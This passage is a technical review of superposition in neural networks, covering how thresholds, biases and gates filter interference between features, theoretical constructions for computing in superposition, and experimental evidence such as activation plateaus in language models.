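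The link between drift and collapse is weak too. The formula for the critical density does not include drift, so the link rests only on a separate heuristic argument. The formula also has no solution for eight features per dimension, the ratio used in Zhou's experiment.

A negative bias removes most of the drift. The average output is 0.40σ with a threshold of zero, 0.083σ with a threshold one standard deviation above zero, 0.0085σ at two standard deviations, and 0.0004σ at three. The bias that Guo and colleagues calculated for 10,000 features, about 2.4 standard deviations below zero, reduces the drift roughly 150-fold. Zhou gives a formula in which a high threshold suppresses the drift exponentially, but the argument about accumulation uses the version without a threshold.

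This protection weakens as more features become active, because a trained bias stays the same while the spread of the interference, σ, grows with the number of active features, k. The table shows the average false output summed over all inactive features in a layer with d = 1,000 dimensions and n = 100,000 features, assuming random directions and active features of strength 1.

| k | Threshold of 0.5, in standard deviations | Total false output, no threshold | Total false output, threshold of 0.5 |
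|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3,990 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 5,640 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 8,920 | 98 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 12,600 | 767 |

The threshold removes nearly all the drift when 10 features are active, but with 100 active, the total false output is several times larger than the combined strength of the active features. This is the same failure as the false positives calculated earlier, measured by total size instead of number. Zhou also acknowledges that a ReLU does not change how often interference exceeds a positive threshold.

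A steady drift is also easier to correct than random errors. The next layer can subtract the average false output with its own bias if that average is the same on every input. Equal false outputs also cancel if the network writes them back along directions that add up to zero. Only the part that changes from input to input is hard to remove, and Zhou's argument does not separate it from the steady part.

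Zhou tested the theory on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that processes both images and text. A sparse autoencoder provided 32,768 directions for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Zhou selected about 500 of these that matched properties of simple objects in the CLEVR image dataset, such as "red" or "cylinder". Zhou then added random sets of the selected directions together, passed each sum through the autoencoder's encoder, and measured the output on all other features. This unwanted output was very small for small sets and rose abruptly for larger ones, at a somewhat smaller set size than the theory predicted.

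The rise is consistent with too many active features overwhelming a threshold, but it does not establish a ratchet. Zhou did not run a linear version for comparison, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the ReLU. Zhou also used the theoretical curve as the baseline for random directions instead of measuring one. The more useful finding is that features of the same kind, such as two colours, overlapped by about 0.15, while random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016.

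### The same number of features, different results

Overlaps of this size can matter more than the number of active features. The table compares sets of ten active features, each at strength 1, in the same layer (d = 1,000, n = 100,000, threshold 0.5). The inactive features have random directions.

| Ten active features | Squared length of h | Readout of each active feature | False positives | Misses |
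|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | about 10 | about 1 | 0.03 | almost none |
| Every pair overlaps by +0.15 | 23.5 | 2.35 | about 55 | 0 |
| Five opposite pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When the active features overlap positively, their contributions make the activation vector h longer, which increases the interference on every other feature. This is the sound part of Zhou's argument. If the active features form opposite pairs instead, their contributions cancel and the filter misses all ten features. We can predict the result from k, d and n alone only when the feature directions are random.

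Slight overlaps with one inactive feature can also add up, as in the earlier example of 20 features that always occur together. In this layer, about 2,900 features overlap with any given feature by more than 0.06, and any ten of them cause a false positive for that feature when they are active together. Ten features chosen at random would almost never all come from this group, but ten features related to one topic might, if related features have similar directions.

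Two active features cause a miss only if their overlap is strongly negative. If both have strength 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the overlap has to be −0.5 or lower, which practically never happens by chance in 1,000 dimensions. In a wide layer, a single pair therefore does damage mostly when training has placed the two features in nearly opposite directions.

Training puts features A and B in nearly opposite directions more often when they rarely occur together. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 networks with a range of widths and activation probabilities, without fixing any directions in advance. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of the networks when they were independent, and in 48% when they never occurred together. Each feature was also slightly rarer when the two never occurred together, so the difference may not be due entirely to correlation.

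A network may filter interference on familiar inputs better than calculations for random directions suggest, because features that are rarely active together can share an axis with little interference, and features that are often active together can support each other. An unusual combination can activate opposite features together or remove the context that a weak feature relies on, even when the number of active features is ordinary.

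## Filtering errors in computation and across layers

Besides storing features and reading them back, a network computes new features from old ones in each layer. The next layer takes the results as input, including any errors. A false positive in one layer can therefore combine with other features and cause more false positives in the next.

Filtering is also harder in the middle of a network. The toy model applies a separate ReLU to each of its n readouts, so it has one threshold per feature. A hidden layer that computes in superposition has fewer neurons than features, so each neuron has to filter several features at once.

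### Combining two readouts

Most of the theory uses the AND of two on-off features as its test case. The AND is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to compute it is to add the two readouts and check whether the sum exceeds 1.5. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both features are active, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

In the earlier example of a layer with d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and 10 active features, a threshold of 0.5 on single readouts makes about one error every 35 inputs. For ANDs, the difficult pairs are those with one active feature, because their readouts already sum to 1 before interference. Each input has about a million such pairs, and the interference on a sum of two readouts has a standard deviation of about 0.14 instead of 0.1. A threshold of 1.5 therefore produces more than 150 false pairs per input on average, compared with only 45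 true pairs. Raising the threshold to 1.7 reduces the average to less than one false pair and less than one miss per input.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be to compute the AND of every pair of features this way. The calculation assumes random directions and a random set of k active features. The table gives the required width for very large layers in which ln k is small compared with ln n.

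| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors close to zero | 16 k ln n | 4 k ln n |
| No errors at all on almost every input | 8 k ln n | 2 k ln n |

Pairs with one active feature vastly outnumber pairs with two, so the best threshold is almost 2 instead of 1.5. Raising the threshold this far nearly doubles the interference that a pair with one active feature can tolerate, and the required width falls with the square of that tolerance.

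The two rows differ because errors are concentrated in a small share of inputs. In the example, the readout of an active feature is sometimes 1.25 or more instead of 1. More than 600 inactive features have readouts above 0.25, and each then forms a false pair with that active feature. This happens to one of the ten active features on only about 4% of inputs, but those inputs add many errors to the average. In a wider layer, such inputs can become so rare that nearly every input is free of errors while the average is still high.

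A high average error count does not show that a typical input has errors. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, far more than any network could hold. At one width, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The gap was much smaller with about a trillion features. The expected number of errors then fell to one at a width only 23% greater than the width at which about 30% of trials were free of errors.

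Filtering before computing can also reduce the required width. For n = k⁴, identifying every active feature with a threshold and then applying exact logic requires a width of about 18 k ln k, while adding raw readouts and applying the best single threshold requires about 50 k ln k. Adding the raw readouts combines their interference, which separate thresholds would remove from each readout first.

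### Neurons that share the work

In these calculations, every AND has its own threshold unit. Computing the AND of every pair of 100,000 features would take five billion units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute these ANDs with far fewer units when only a few features are active.

In this construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with a weight of 1 for each, and has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore 0 if at most one feature in its subset is active, 1 if two are, and 2 if three are. To find the AND of features A and B, the next layer averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

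Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 5%. About 25 neurons then read both features in any given pair, so 10,000 neurons can compute the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs. If only features A and B are active, all 25 neurons that read both output 1, so their average output is 1. If A is active with one feature other than B, only those of the 25 neurons that also read this other feature have a positive output, so the average is about 0.05.

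This works only if the number of active features, k, is capped. If A is active without B but 21 other features are active, each of the 25 neurons receives input from about one of the others, and the average rises to 1.05. The average is also 1.05 when A, B and one other feature are active, so a single threshold in the next layer cannot separate the two cases. Hänni and colleagues assume a fixed cap on k in their main results. Their more general proofs let k grow with the width d, but only up to about the cube root of d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

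The example also assumes that each feature arrives on its own input line. If the features arrive in superposition, each neuron works with readouts, and even an inactive feature's readout contains some interference. A neuron that reads 50 features adds up 50 of these small errors. Hänni and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard than support recovery, requiring every readout to be within a small error ε of 0 or 1 on every allowed input. If a threshold only just separates active from inactive features, the next layer may be unable to compute an AND, because a tiny difference in its input would have to produce a large difference in its output.

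Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases also makes every AND readable. Being able to read a combination of two concepts from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

### How leakage returns in the second layer

Small errors from one layer of ANDs can grow as later layers process them. To see how, suppose a network of width d contains T small circuits, each with w neurons per layer. The circuits have more neurons in total than the network does, so they have to share neurons. Only z circuits are active on a given input, and the rest should stay at zero.

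In the first layer, the active circuits leak into others that share neurons with them. The readout of an inactive circuit then has a small error, typically about √(zw/d). So far, the only effect on the active circuits is a little leakage between them.

The second layer applies the weights of every circuit, including the inactive ones. So inactive circuits that received leakage produce small outputs, and some of these land on neurons that the active circuits are using. The error in the active circuits rises to about √(zTw²/d²). This is about √(Tw/d) times the first layer's error, where Tw/d is the number of circuit neurons per network neuron.

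A threshold can stop part of this process. The ReLU removes leakage into neurons that no active circuit is using, provided the disturbances are small enough to leave those neurons below zero. But a neuron that an active circuit is using has to let the signal through, and the noise passes with it. The table shows rough estimates, without constant factors, for 10,000 circuits of 4 neurons each in a network of width 10,000, with 2 circuits active.

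| Layer | Error in active circuits, with threshold | Error without threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 14 |

The error doubles in every layer after the second without the threshold, but the threshold keeps the errors independent enough that their total grows only with the square root of depth. Keeping the error below the signal on every input limits the number of circuits to about d²/(z²w²), again ignoring logarithmic factors, but the number of features a layer can merely store can grow exponentially with d.

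Experiments with a single layer of computation miss most of this problem. The largest errors appear only when a second layer processes the leakage from the first, so training does not lead a one-layer network to learn a filter against them.

### Error-correction layers

Hänni and colleagues deal with growing errors by placing a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. The correction layer takes in features with noisy readouts and outputs the same features with less noise.

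The layer assigns each feature to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each. Every neuron adds up the signed readouts of the features assigned to it. Without noise, this sum would be a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1, because two active features seldom share a neuron. The layer then rounds each sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase-shaped function made from several ReLUs. The function is flat near each whole number, so any error smaller than 1/3 disappears.

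The rounded values form a new activation vector in which each feature has a new direction. These directions also overlap, so some interference remains, but it no longer depends on the amount of incoming noise. The rounding fails if the noise on a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if so many active features share the neuron that their sum lies outside the staircase.

The first kind of failure limits how many features the layer can handle. Each neuron adds up about n/√(dk) readouts. If each readout has an independent error of about √(k/d), the squared error of the sum is about

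(n / √(dk)) × (k/d) = n√k / d^1.5.

This has to stay small, so n can be at most of order d^1.5/√k. For a fixed k, a layer of width d can correct about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Those factors matter at ordinary sizes. With d = 10,000 and k = 4, each feature is assigned to about 50 neurons, and each readout has an error of about 0.02. With 2,000 features, the sums have errors of about 0.06, so rounding almost always works. But 2,000 features would fit in 10,000 dimensions without overlap. With 20,000 features, the errors are about 0.2, and roughly a tenth of the neurons would round to the wrong number. Assigning each feature to fewer neurons would help. The theorem describes how capacity grows in very wide layers and does not give a practical limit for a particular width.

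A network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features at each step by alternating AND layers with correction layers. The circuit can have any depth polynomial in its width, and the network needs twice as many layers as the circuit. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most k features active at every step of the circuit. This condition is easy to break. If 10 features were active, one layer computed the AND of every pair, and the next layer used them all, the number of active features would rise from 10 to 45 in a single step.

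### Thresholding after each stage

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, get closer to d² features with a different construction. A network of width d can compute n chosen ANDs if d is of order √n × ln n, which allows about d²/(ln d)² ANDs.

Their basic method gives each AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The layer sends both inputs of the AND to this channel and subtracts 1, so that the channel's neurons are active only if both inputs are. It then averages over the channel and writes the result in a fresh random code. Two further ReLU steps clean up each neuron's value:

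y = ReLU(x − 1/4), followed by 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

Any x below 1/4 becomes exactly 0, and any x above 3/4 becomes exactly 1. If the noise is always less than 1/4, none of it reaches the next stage, so Adler and Shavit can chain any number of stages without accumulating error. The random construction occasionally produces a faulty network, but its designer can test every pair of inputs and start again if one fails.

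The thresholds act on the d neurons, not the n features, because a network of this width has too few neurons for one threshold per feature. So the noise has to be small in the compressed vector itself. This becomes difficult when one feature takes part in many ANDs, because its channels cover so many neurons that the channels of two active features often overlap by chance. For a million outputs, the basic method works for features that take part in at most about 32 ANDs each. Adler and Shavit use other arrangements for features that take part in more.

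They also prove that no network can do much better. Their argument starts from an even simpler task, in which the network only rearranges n features into any order its designer chooses. There are n! possible orders, so the weights need about n log₂ n bits to distinguish them. A d × d matrix with a fixed number of bits per weight holds of order d² bits, so n can be at most of order d²/ln d. For a million features and 8-bit weights, a single matrix would need a width of at least about 1,500. This limit applies to any activation function, and a similar one holds even if the network may fail on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half.

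The near-quadratic method has higher capacity, but the width it needs grows faster with the number of active features. Its main construction allows only two active features. For k active features, the width grows by a further factor of order k × 2ᵏ × ln n, compared with k² for the d^1.5 construction of Hänni and colleagues. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the near-quadratic method needs less width with 10 active features only when n exceeds about a trillion.

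Both methods rely on features being either on or off, so that rounding can correct a reading of 0.9 to 1. If feature strengths vary, a threshold cannot correct the readings of active features, as in the pentagon, and these errors carry over to the next layer.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show what weights can do, but training may not find anything like them. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small trained networks. The most debated experiments use a task called compressed computation, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. In this task, a layer of 50 neurons has to output the ReLU of each of 100 features.

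The original network did better than one that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, so it seemed to compute in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to the network's residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons and adds it to the output. In this model, the connection had the same effect as adding a small mixture of other features to each target. The network did better by exploiting this mixture rather than by sharing neurons between features.

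*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* removes the residual connection and changes the loss. Each of the 100 features is active with probability 0.02, at a strength between −1 and 1, so an input has two active features on average. The network computes only half the features when trained with the usual squared error, but computes all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 have the same effect as four.

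The fourth-power network assigns features to neurons in a way that resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The other weights are slightly negative, at about −0.02. The network has no biases, but these negative weights have a similar effect. An active feature with a positive strength pushes the neurons outside its set slightly below zero, and the ReLU sets their outputs to zero.

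To test whether these sets of neurons identify the features, the study moved the activity produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. For every pair of features with sets of equal size, the second feature then had the largest output. The exact choice of sets matters less than how much they overlap. A hand-made network with random sets of five neurons had 1.9 times the loss of the trained one. Rearranging the sets to reduce their overlaps lowered this to 1.36 times, and also giving every neuron the same number of features lowered it to 1.12 times.

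This is good evidence that the network computes more functions than it has neurons. It is weaker evidence about deeper networks, because this network has only one layer of computation and the features are separate in its input. When the input compressed the 100 features into 50 dimensions, the error was still spread over all the features, but less evenly. The study leaves open whether a deeper network would develop anything like an error-correction layer.

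### Why the loss decides how much interference is acceptable

The squares of a hundred errors of 0.1 add up to 1, the same as the square of a single error of 1. The fourth powers of the hundred small errors add up to only 0.01. So a squared loss penalizes widespread leakage and one complete miss equally, while a fourth-power loss penalizes the leakage much less.

In compressed computation, the 100 outputs are linear readouts of only 50 neurons, and no ReLU follows to remove the leakage between features. When each input has one active feature of strength 1, the squared error summed over the outputs averages at least 0.5 per input. A network that computes 50 of the features perfectly and ignores the rest already achieves this minimum, so sharing neurons cannot improve on it.

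To estimate what happens with the fourth power, suppose the leakage is as small and even as the Welch bound allows. An active feature then leaks about 0.1 of its output into each of the other 99. If the network scales all its outputs by a factor c, the loss is

(1 − c)⁴ + 99 × (0.1005c)⁴.

The first term is the error on the active feature, and the second is the leakage. The loss is smallest at c = 0.82, where it is about 0.006, compared with an average of 0.5 for dropping half the features. This value of c is very close to the slope of 0.81 in the trained network described earlier, which had weakened outputs.

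On the training inputs, which often have several active features, the trained network's loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that drops half the features. But under squared error, the same even leakage with c = 0.82 would give an error of about 0.71 per lone feature, compared with 0.5 for the network that drops half. Which network is better therefore depends on how heavily the loss penalizes large errors relative to small ones.

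Borobia and colleagues compared the two losses more widely in 400 small networks, varying the width, the number of features per dimension and how often features were active. The table shows their results for networks with twice as many features as dimensions. Each number is the limit on active features for the worst feature, the same measure as in their earlier results for random directions.

| Width | Squared loss | Fourth-power loss | Untrained random directions |
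|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

With squared loss, the worst feature becomes unreadable on some inputs as soon as two features are active. Some features have much shorter directions than others, so combinations of other features can easily be mistaken for them. A network that neglects some features scores badly on a test of the worst feature, however well it handles the rest. The test does confirm that squared loss sacrifices some features, while fourth-power loss protects all of them.

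The advantage over random directions is modest. As a percentage of the random limit, it shrinks from 42% at width 50 to 18% at width 400. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so the wider ones may not have trained for long enough.

Borobia and colleagues separately kept random directions fixed and trained only the readouts. This left the worst-case limit roughly unchanged, so the gain in the table comes from better directions. The trained readouts let through almost twice as much mean squared interference as the best possible linear readouts of the same directions, but at width 100 their loss on the training task was 4.7 times lower.

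Superposition still lowers the loss in the original toy model, even though that loss is squared, because the final ReLU removes most of the small errors before the loss is calculated. A later layer can filter an earlier layer's errors in the same way. If it applies a threshold, a hundred errors of 0.1 may vanish while a single error of 1 gets through, so the fourth-power loss may be a better measure than squared loss of how much the errors affect such a layer. Training a language model penalises only its final predictions, so the harm from interference in a middle layer depends on what the later layers do with it.

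## Thresholds, biases and gates in language models

In a toy model, every feature has its own readout, bias and ReLU, so the filter is easy to find. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, and they probably far outnumber the neurons in its feed-forward layers, which do most of the nonlinear processing of each token. The evidence for a filter is therefore indirect. Some researchers have looked for weights and biases that could act as a threshold, while others have disturbed a model's activations and checked whether its output stays the same.

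### Negative biases in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues studied the Pythia family of language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a feature from the outputs of a few neurons, or even one. For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", they searched for neurons that respond when the two words occur together but not when either word is paired with a different one.

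The early layers contained many such neurons, but on a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven". A group of neurons that all respond to the same phrase can still identify it if each neuron also responds to a different set of other phrases. For example, adding the outputs of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data.

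Packing many features into a few dimensions requires large weights and strongly negative biases, as in the earlier example with features spaced around a circle. Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector. The early layers clearly stood out for this combination of large weights and negative biases. The researchers concluded that roughly the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use superposition much more than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single feature, such as French text.

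Later work linked the same signs to neurons with only one meaning. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined neurons that respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starts. These neurons usually have larger input weights and more negative biases than others in their layer. They are rarely active but occasionally reach very high values, as expected of a neuron that detects one feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that neurons with negative biases responded to one feature and neurons with positive biases to several. Starting training with negative biases produced mostly single-feature neurons, and this also worked with GELU.

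These findings are compatible because Gurnee and colleagues compared layers, while the study of universal neurons compared neurons within a layer. A negative bias is useful both for a neuron that detects one rare feature and for one that helps detect hundreds of phrases, so the bias alone does not show how many features a neuron serves.

A negative bias does not show that the weak inputs it blocks are interference. A neuron that detects "social security" has to stay off when only one of the two words is present. If each word adds 1 to the neuron's input, the neuron needs a bias of about −1.5 even if no features overlap.

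### Filtering without bias terms

Pythia and GPT-2 have biases in their feed-forward layers, but many newer models, including the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, do not. These models also use gates. Each neuron has two weight vectors, g and u, and its output is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

where h is the activation vector after normalisation and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth function similar to GELU. Without a bias, even a ReLU would let all positive interference through, so if these models filter interference, something else has to do the work of the bias.

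The gate could filter interference by multiplying two small numbers. The table shows the output for several readings, as a percentage of the output for a reading of 1. The gated column assumes that both weight vectors produce the same reading. Where the ReLU has a bias, the bias is −0.3.

| Reading | ReLU, no bias | ReLU with bias | SiLU alone | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0% | 0% | −17% | 5% |
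| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 24% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% | 43% | 21% |

The gate strongly suppresses small readings but never removes them completely. Like a bias, it also makes weak features weaker than they should be. In a real layer, g and u differ, so interference often affects the two readings differently, and the products of g and u can partly cancel when a later layer adds them.

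A toy network in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, works on a similar principle. It cleans up noisy inputs with two active features out of as many as 16,384, using 1,024 neurons and no biases. Its activation function, the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, is almost flat near zero. So a network can filter interference without biases, but a brief search found no direct test of whether language models use their gates to do this.

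A constant direction in the activations could replace the bias more exactly. If every activation vector has a component of size m along the same direction, a neuron that gives that direction a weight of −a subtracts am from its reading on every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that constant components can have this kind of effect. In many networks, especially biology and vision models, a few dimensions have large values on all inputs. These values shift the readings of a sparse autoencoder so far that most of its units are permanently inactive before training starts. However, this is an unintended effect in a tool for reading networks, and it does not show that a network itself uses such a component.

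Language models also have a few extremely large activations, often in a fixed dimension at the first token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to make them unnecessary by giving models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The large values reappeared inside that channel, which the paper presents as evidence that they have a function. Neurons at later tokens could use them as a bias only if attention carried a constant contribution forward from the first token.

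Rescaling during normalisation cannot create a threshold by itself, because multiplying a reading by a positive number does not change its sign. But when the threshold comes from a fixed bias, normalisation changes the main error on inputs with many active features from false positives to misses, as explained earlier. A threshold made from a constant direction would shrink along with the signal, so the main error would still be false positives. Models with and without biases might therefore fail differently, provided the component along the constant direction does not depend on how many features are active.

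Negative weights may also substitute for biases, as they partly did in the earlier network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to output the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, enough for an exact solution, each input affected only its own output. With fewer neurons, inputs also excited unrelated outputs, and inhibition cancelled that excitation.

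Hamblin and colleagues then looked for this pattern in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In its deeper layers, an image that both strongly excited and strongly inhibited one neuron often did the same to many others, as one would expect if interference was the cause. But some functions need inhibition even without superposition. For example, a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on has to cancel the excitation when both are on. In a large network, Hamblin and colleagues could not reliably separate this kind of inhibition from the kind that removes interference.

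### Interference weights

When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, show this by rewriting the toy model as

x′ = ReLU(Ux + b), where U = WᵀW.

The entry Uᵢⱼ is the effective weight from input feature j to output feature i, and it equals the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ. The model's task is to connect each feature only to itself, so any nonzero weight between two different features is an interference weight, which exists only because the features share dimensions. A researcher reading the weights could mistake interference weights for part of the model's reasoning.

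Olah and colleagues give two ways to separate interference weights from useful ones. One compares the actual weights with those the model would learn if it did not have to compress the features, and counts the difference as interference. The other removes one weight at a time and measures the change in the loss. In their tests, they counted a weight as useful if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The two methods can give different results. For example, if compression made the model leave out a useful connection, the first method would count the missing weight as an error, but the second would miss it because there is no weight to remove.

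The second measure also depends on how many features are active in each input. If the bias filters out a weight's effect when few features are active, removing the weight barely changes the loss on those inputs, even if the weight contributes to false positives when many features are active.

To see what interference weights look like, Olah and colleagues trained two toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not have separated them.

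The evidence from a real model is that its weights show similar patterns. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a one-layer language model and calculated each feature's weight for each possible next token, meaning how much the feature raised or lowered that token's score. The weights for a feature that detects Hebrew had a distribution similar to the toy model's. For a feature that detects base64, a way of writing data as text, the weights for relevant and irrelevant tokens overlapped in size. Weights from two separately trained models only partly matched, as in the toy models.

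In that language model, no threshold comes between the features and the token scores, so these patterns are a sign that interference reaches the output, not that a filter is at work. The true weights are also unknown, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence. Checking every weight in a large model is impractical, since ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections. In the toy model, measures that take less computation, such as a weight's size or how often it has an effect, were fairly good at finding the most useful weights.

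### Activation plateaus

If a network removes interference as it computes, as in the theoretical error-correction layers, it should also remove small amounts of artificial noise. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this in GPT-2 small. They rotated activation vectors from near the start of the model towards random directions, without changing their length, and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next token changed.

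The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Heimersheim and Mendel call this flat region an activation plateau. For synthetic vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed as soon as the rotation began.

A rotation of 40 degrees is large. Afterwards, the component along the original vector is 77% of the total length, and the component along the random direction is 64%. In a simple threshold model with random feature directions, interference on inactive features depends on the length of the activation vector. The rotation doesn't change this length, so it mainly weakens the active features. If these have strength 1 and the threshold is 0.5, a typical active feature stays above the threshold for rotations of up to 60 degrees.

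But a single ReLU would not produce a plateau, because the outputs of active features would shrink throughout the rotation. A plateau requires something that also restores their strength, such as a function that levels off or a series of layers that gradually correct the activations.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024). They moved in small steps from one prompt's activation vector to another's and fed each intermediate vector into the rest of the model. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped close to the second's and stayed there. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In untrained models, the output changed almost steadily, so the architecture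 alone does not produce the plateaus. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

In the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between two prompts, but the output appeared to cross only one boundary, so the edge of a plateau is not simply the threshold of one neuron.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the effect to the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of these layers constant during the interpolation, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus became flatter with each additional layer between the disturbance and the measurement, which fits gradual correction better than a single filter. They were also almost unchanged in a version of the model without layer normalisation,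 although that version was first trained with normalisation, which was later removed.

Newer models without feed-forward biases behave in a similar way, so these responses do not require such biases. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied versions of Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 with seven or eight billion parameters. They followed a circle through two activation vectors and measured how much several layers stretched each part of it. Between two vectors from real text, the circle crossed a barrier where the layers pushed neighbouring points apart. Synthetic vectors with similar statistics generally had no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model.

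### What else could cause a plateau

A network without superposition could also tolerate noise. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that residual connections create many parallel paths through a model, so no single path is essential. This redundancy could explain the tolerance, but it does not by itself predict a sharp jump at the edge of a plateau.

Another possibility is that real activations lie on a surface with relatively few dimensions and that later layers push disturbed vectors back towards it. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations to unusual positions and found that they tended to return towards their normal path through the layers. How much they returned depended on where and at which layer they were disturbed. A network could learn to do this without a separate threshold for each feature.

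Plateaus may also separate groups of similar predictions, whether or not features interfere. Most of these experiments disturb activations near the start of the model, where the vector still depends heavily on the current token. Text never contains a token halfway between "very" and "in", so a model might learn to treat an intermediate vector as one or the other. Janiak and colleagues found sharp jumps between prompts that ended in these two words, but an almost steady change between prompts that ended in "mist" and "dust".

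*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built activations by adding directions from a sparse autoencoder. These did not have plateaus like those around real activations. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest account, in which an activation is a sum of features and the model filters out everything else. The autoencoder's directions may not be the true features, or a plateau may depend on which features occur together as well as on how many there are.

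### Single features and mixtures

If a filter has a threshold for each feature, a disturbance concentrated on one feature should cross that feature's threshold more easily than a disturbance of the same size spread over many features. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to directions towards other real activations than to random directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the random comparison, which had involved subtracting the original activation. Compared with a better baseline, directions from sparse autoencoders had larger or smaller effects depending on the autoencoder, and Heimersheim became less confident in the earlier result.

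Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a test that compares directions with mixtures of themselves. They estimated feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, they rotated activations towards one direction, another direction or a mixture of both until the change late in the model passed a set level. If a and b are the amounts of the two directions in the disturbance, measured so that either direction alone reaches the level at an amount of 1, they describe the boundary as

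a^q + b^q = 1.

If q is 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters. Such a response can single out at most d independent directions, and under superposition there are more features than that. If q is above 2, a mixture of directions has to be larger than a disturbance along one direction to have the same effect. With fully independent thresholds, an even mixture of two directions would have to be 41% larger. The last column of the table gives the extra size needed at each measured exponent.

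| Type of direction | Mean q | 95% interval | Extra size of an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Common sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
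| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

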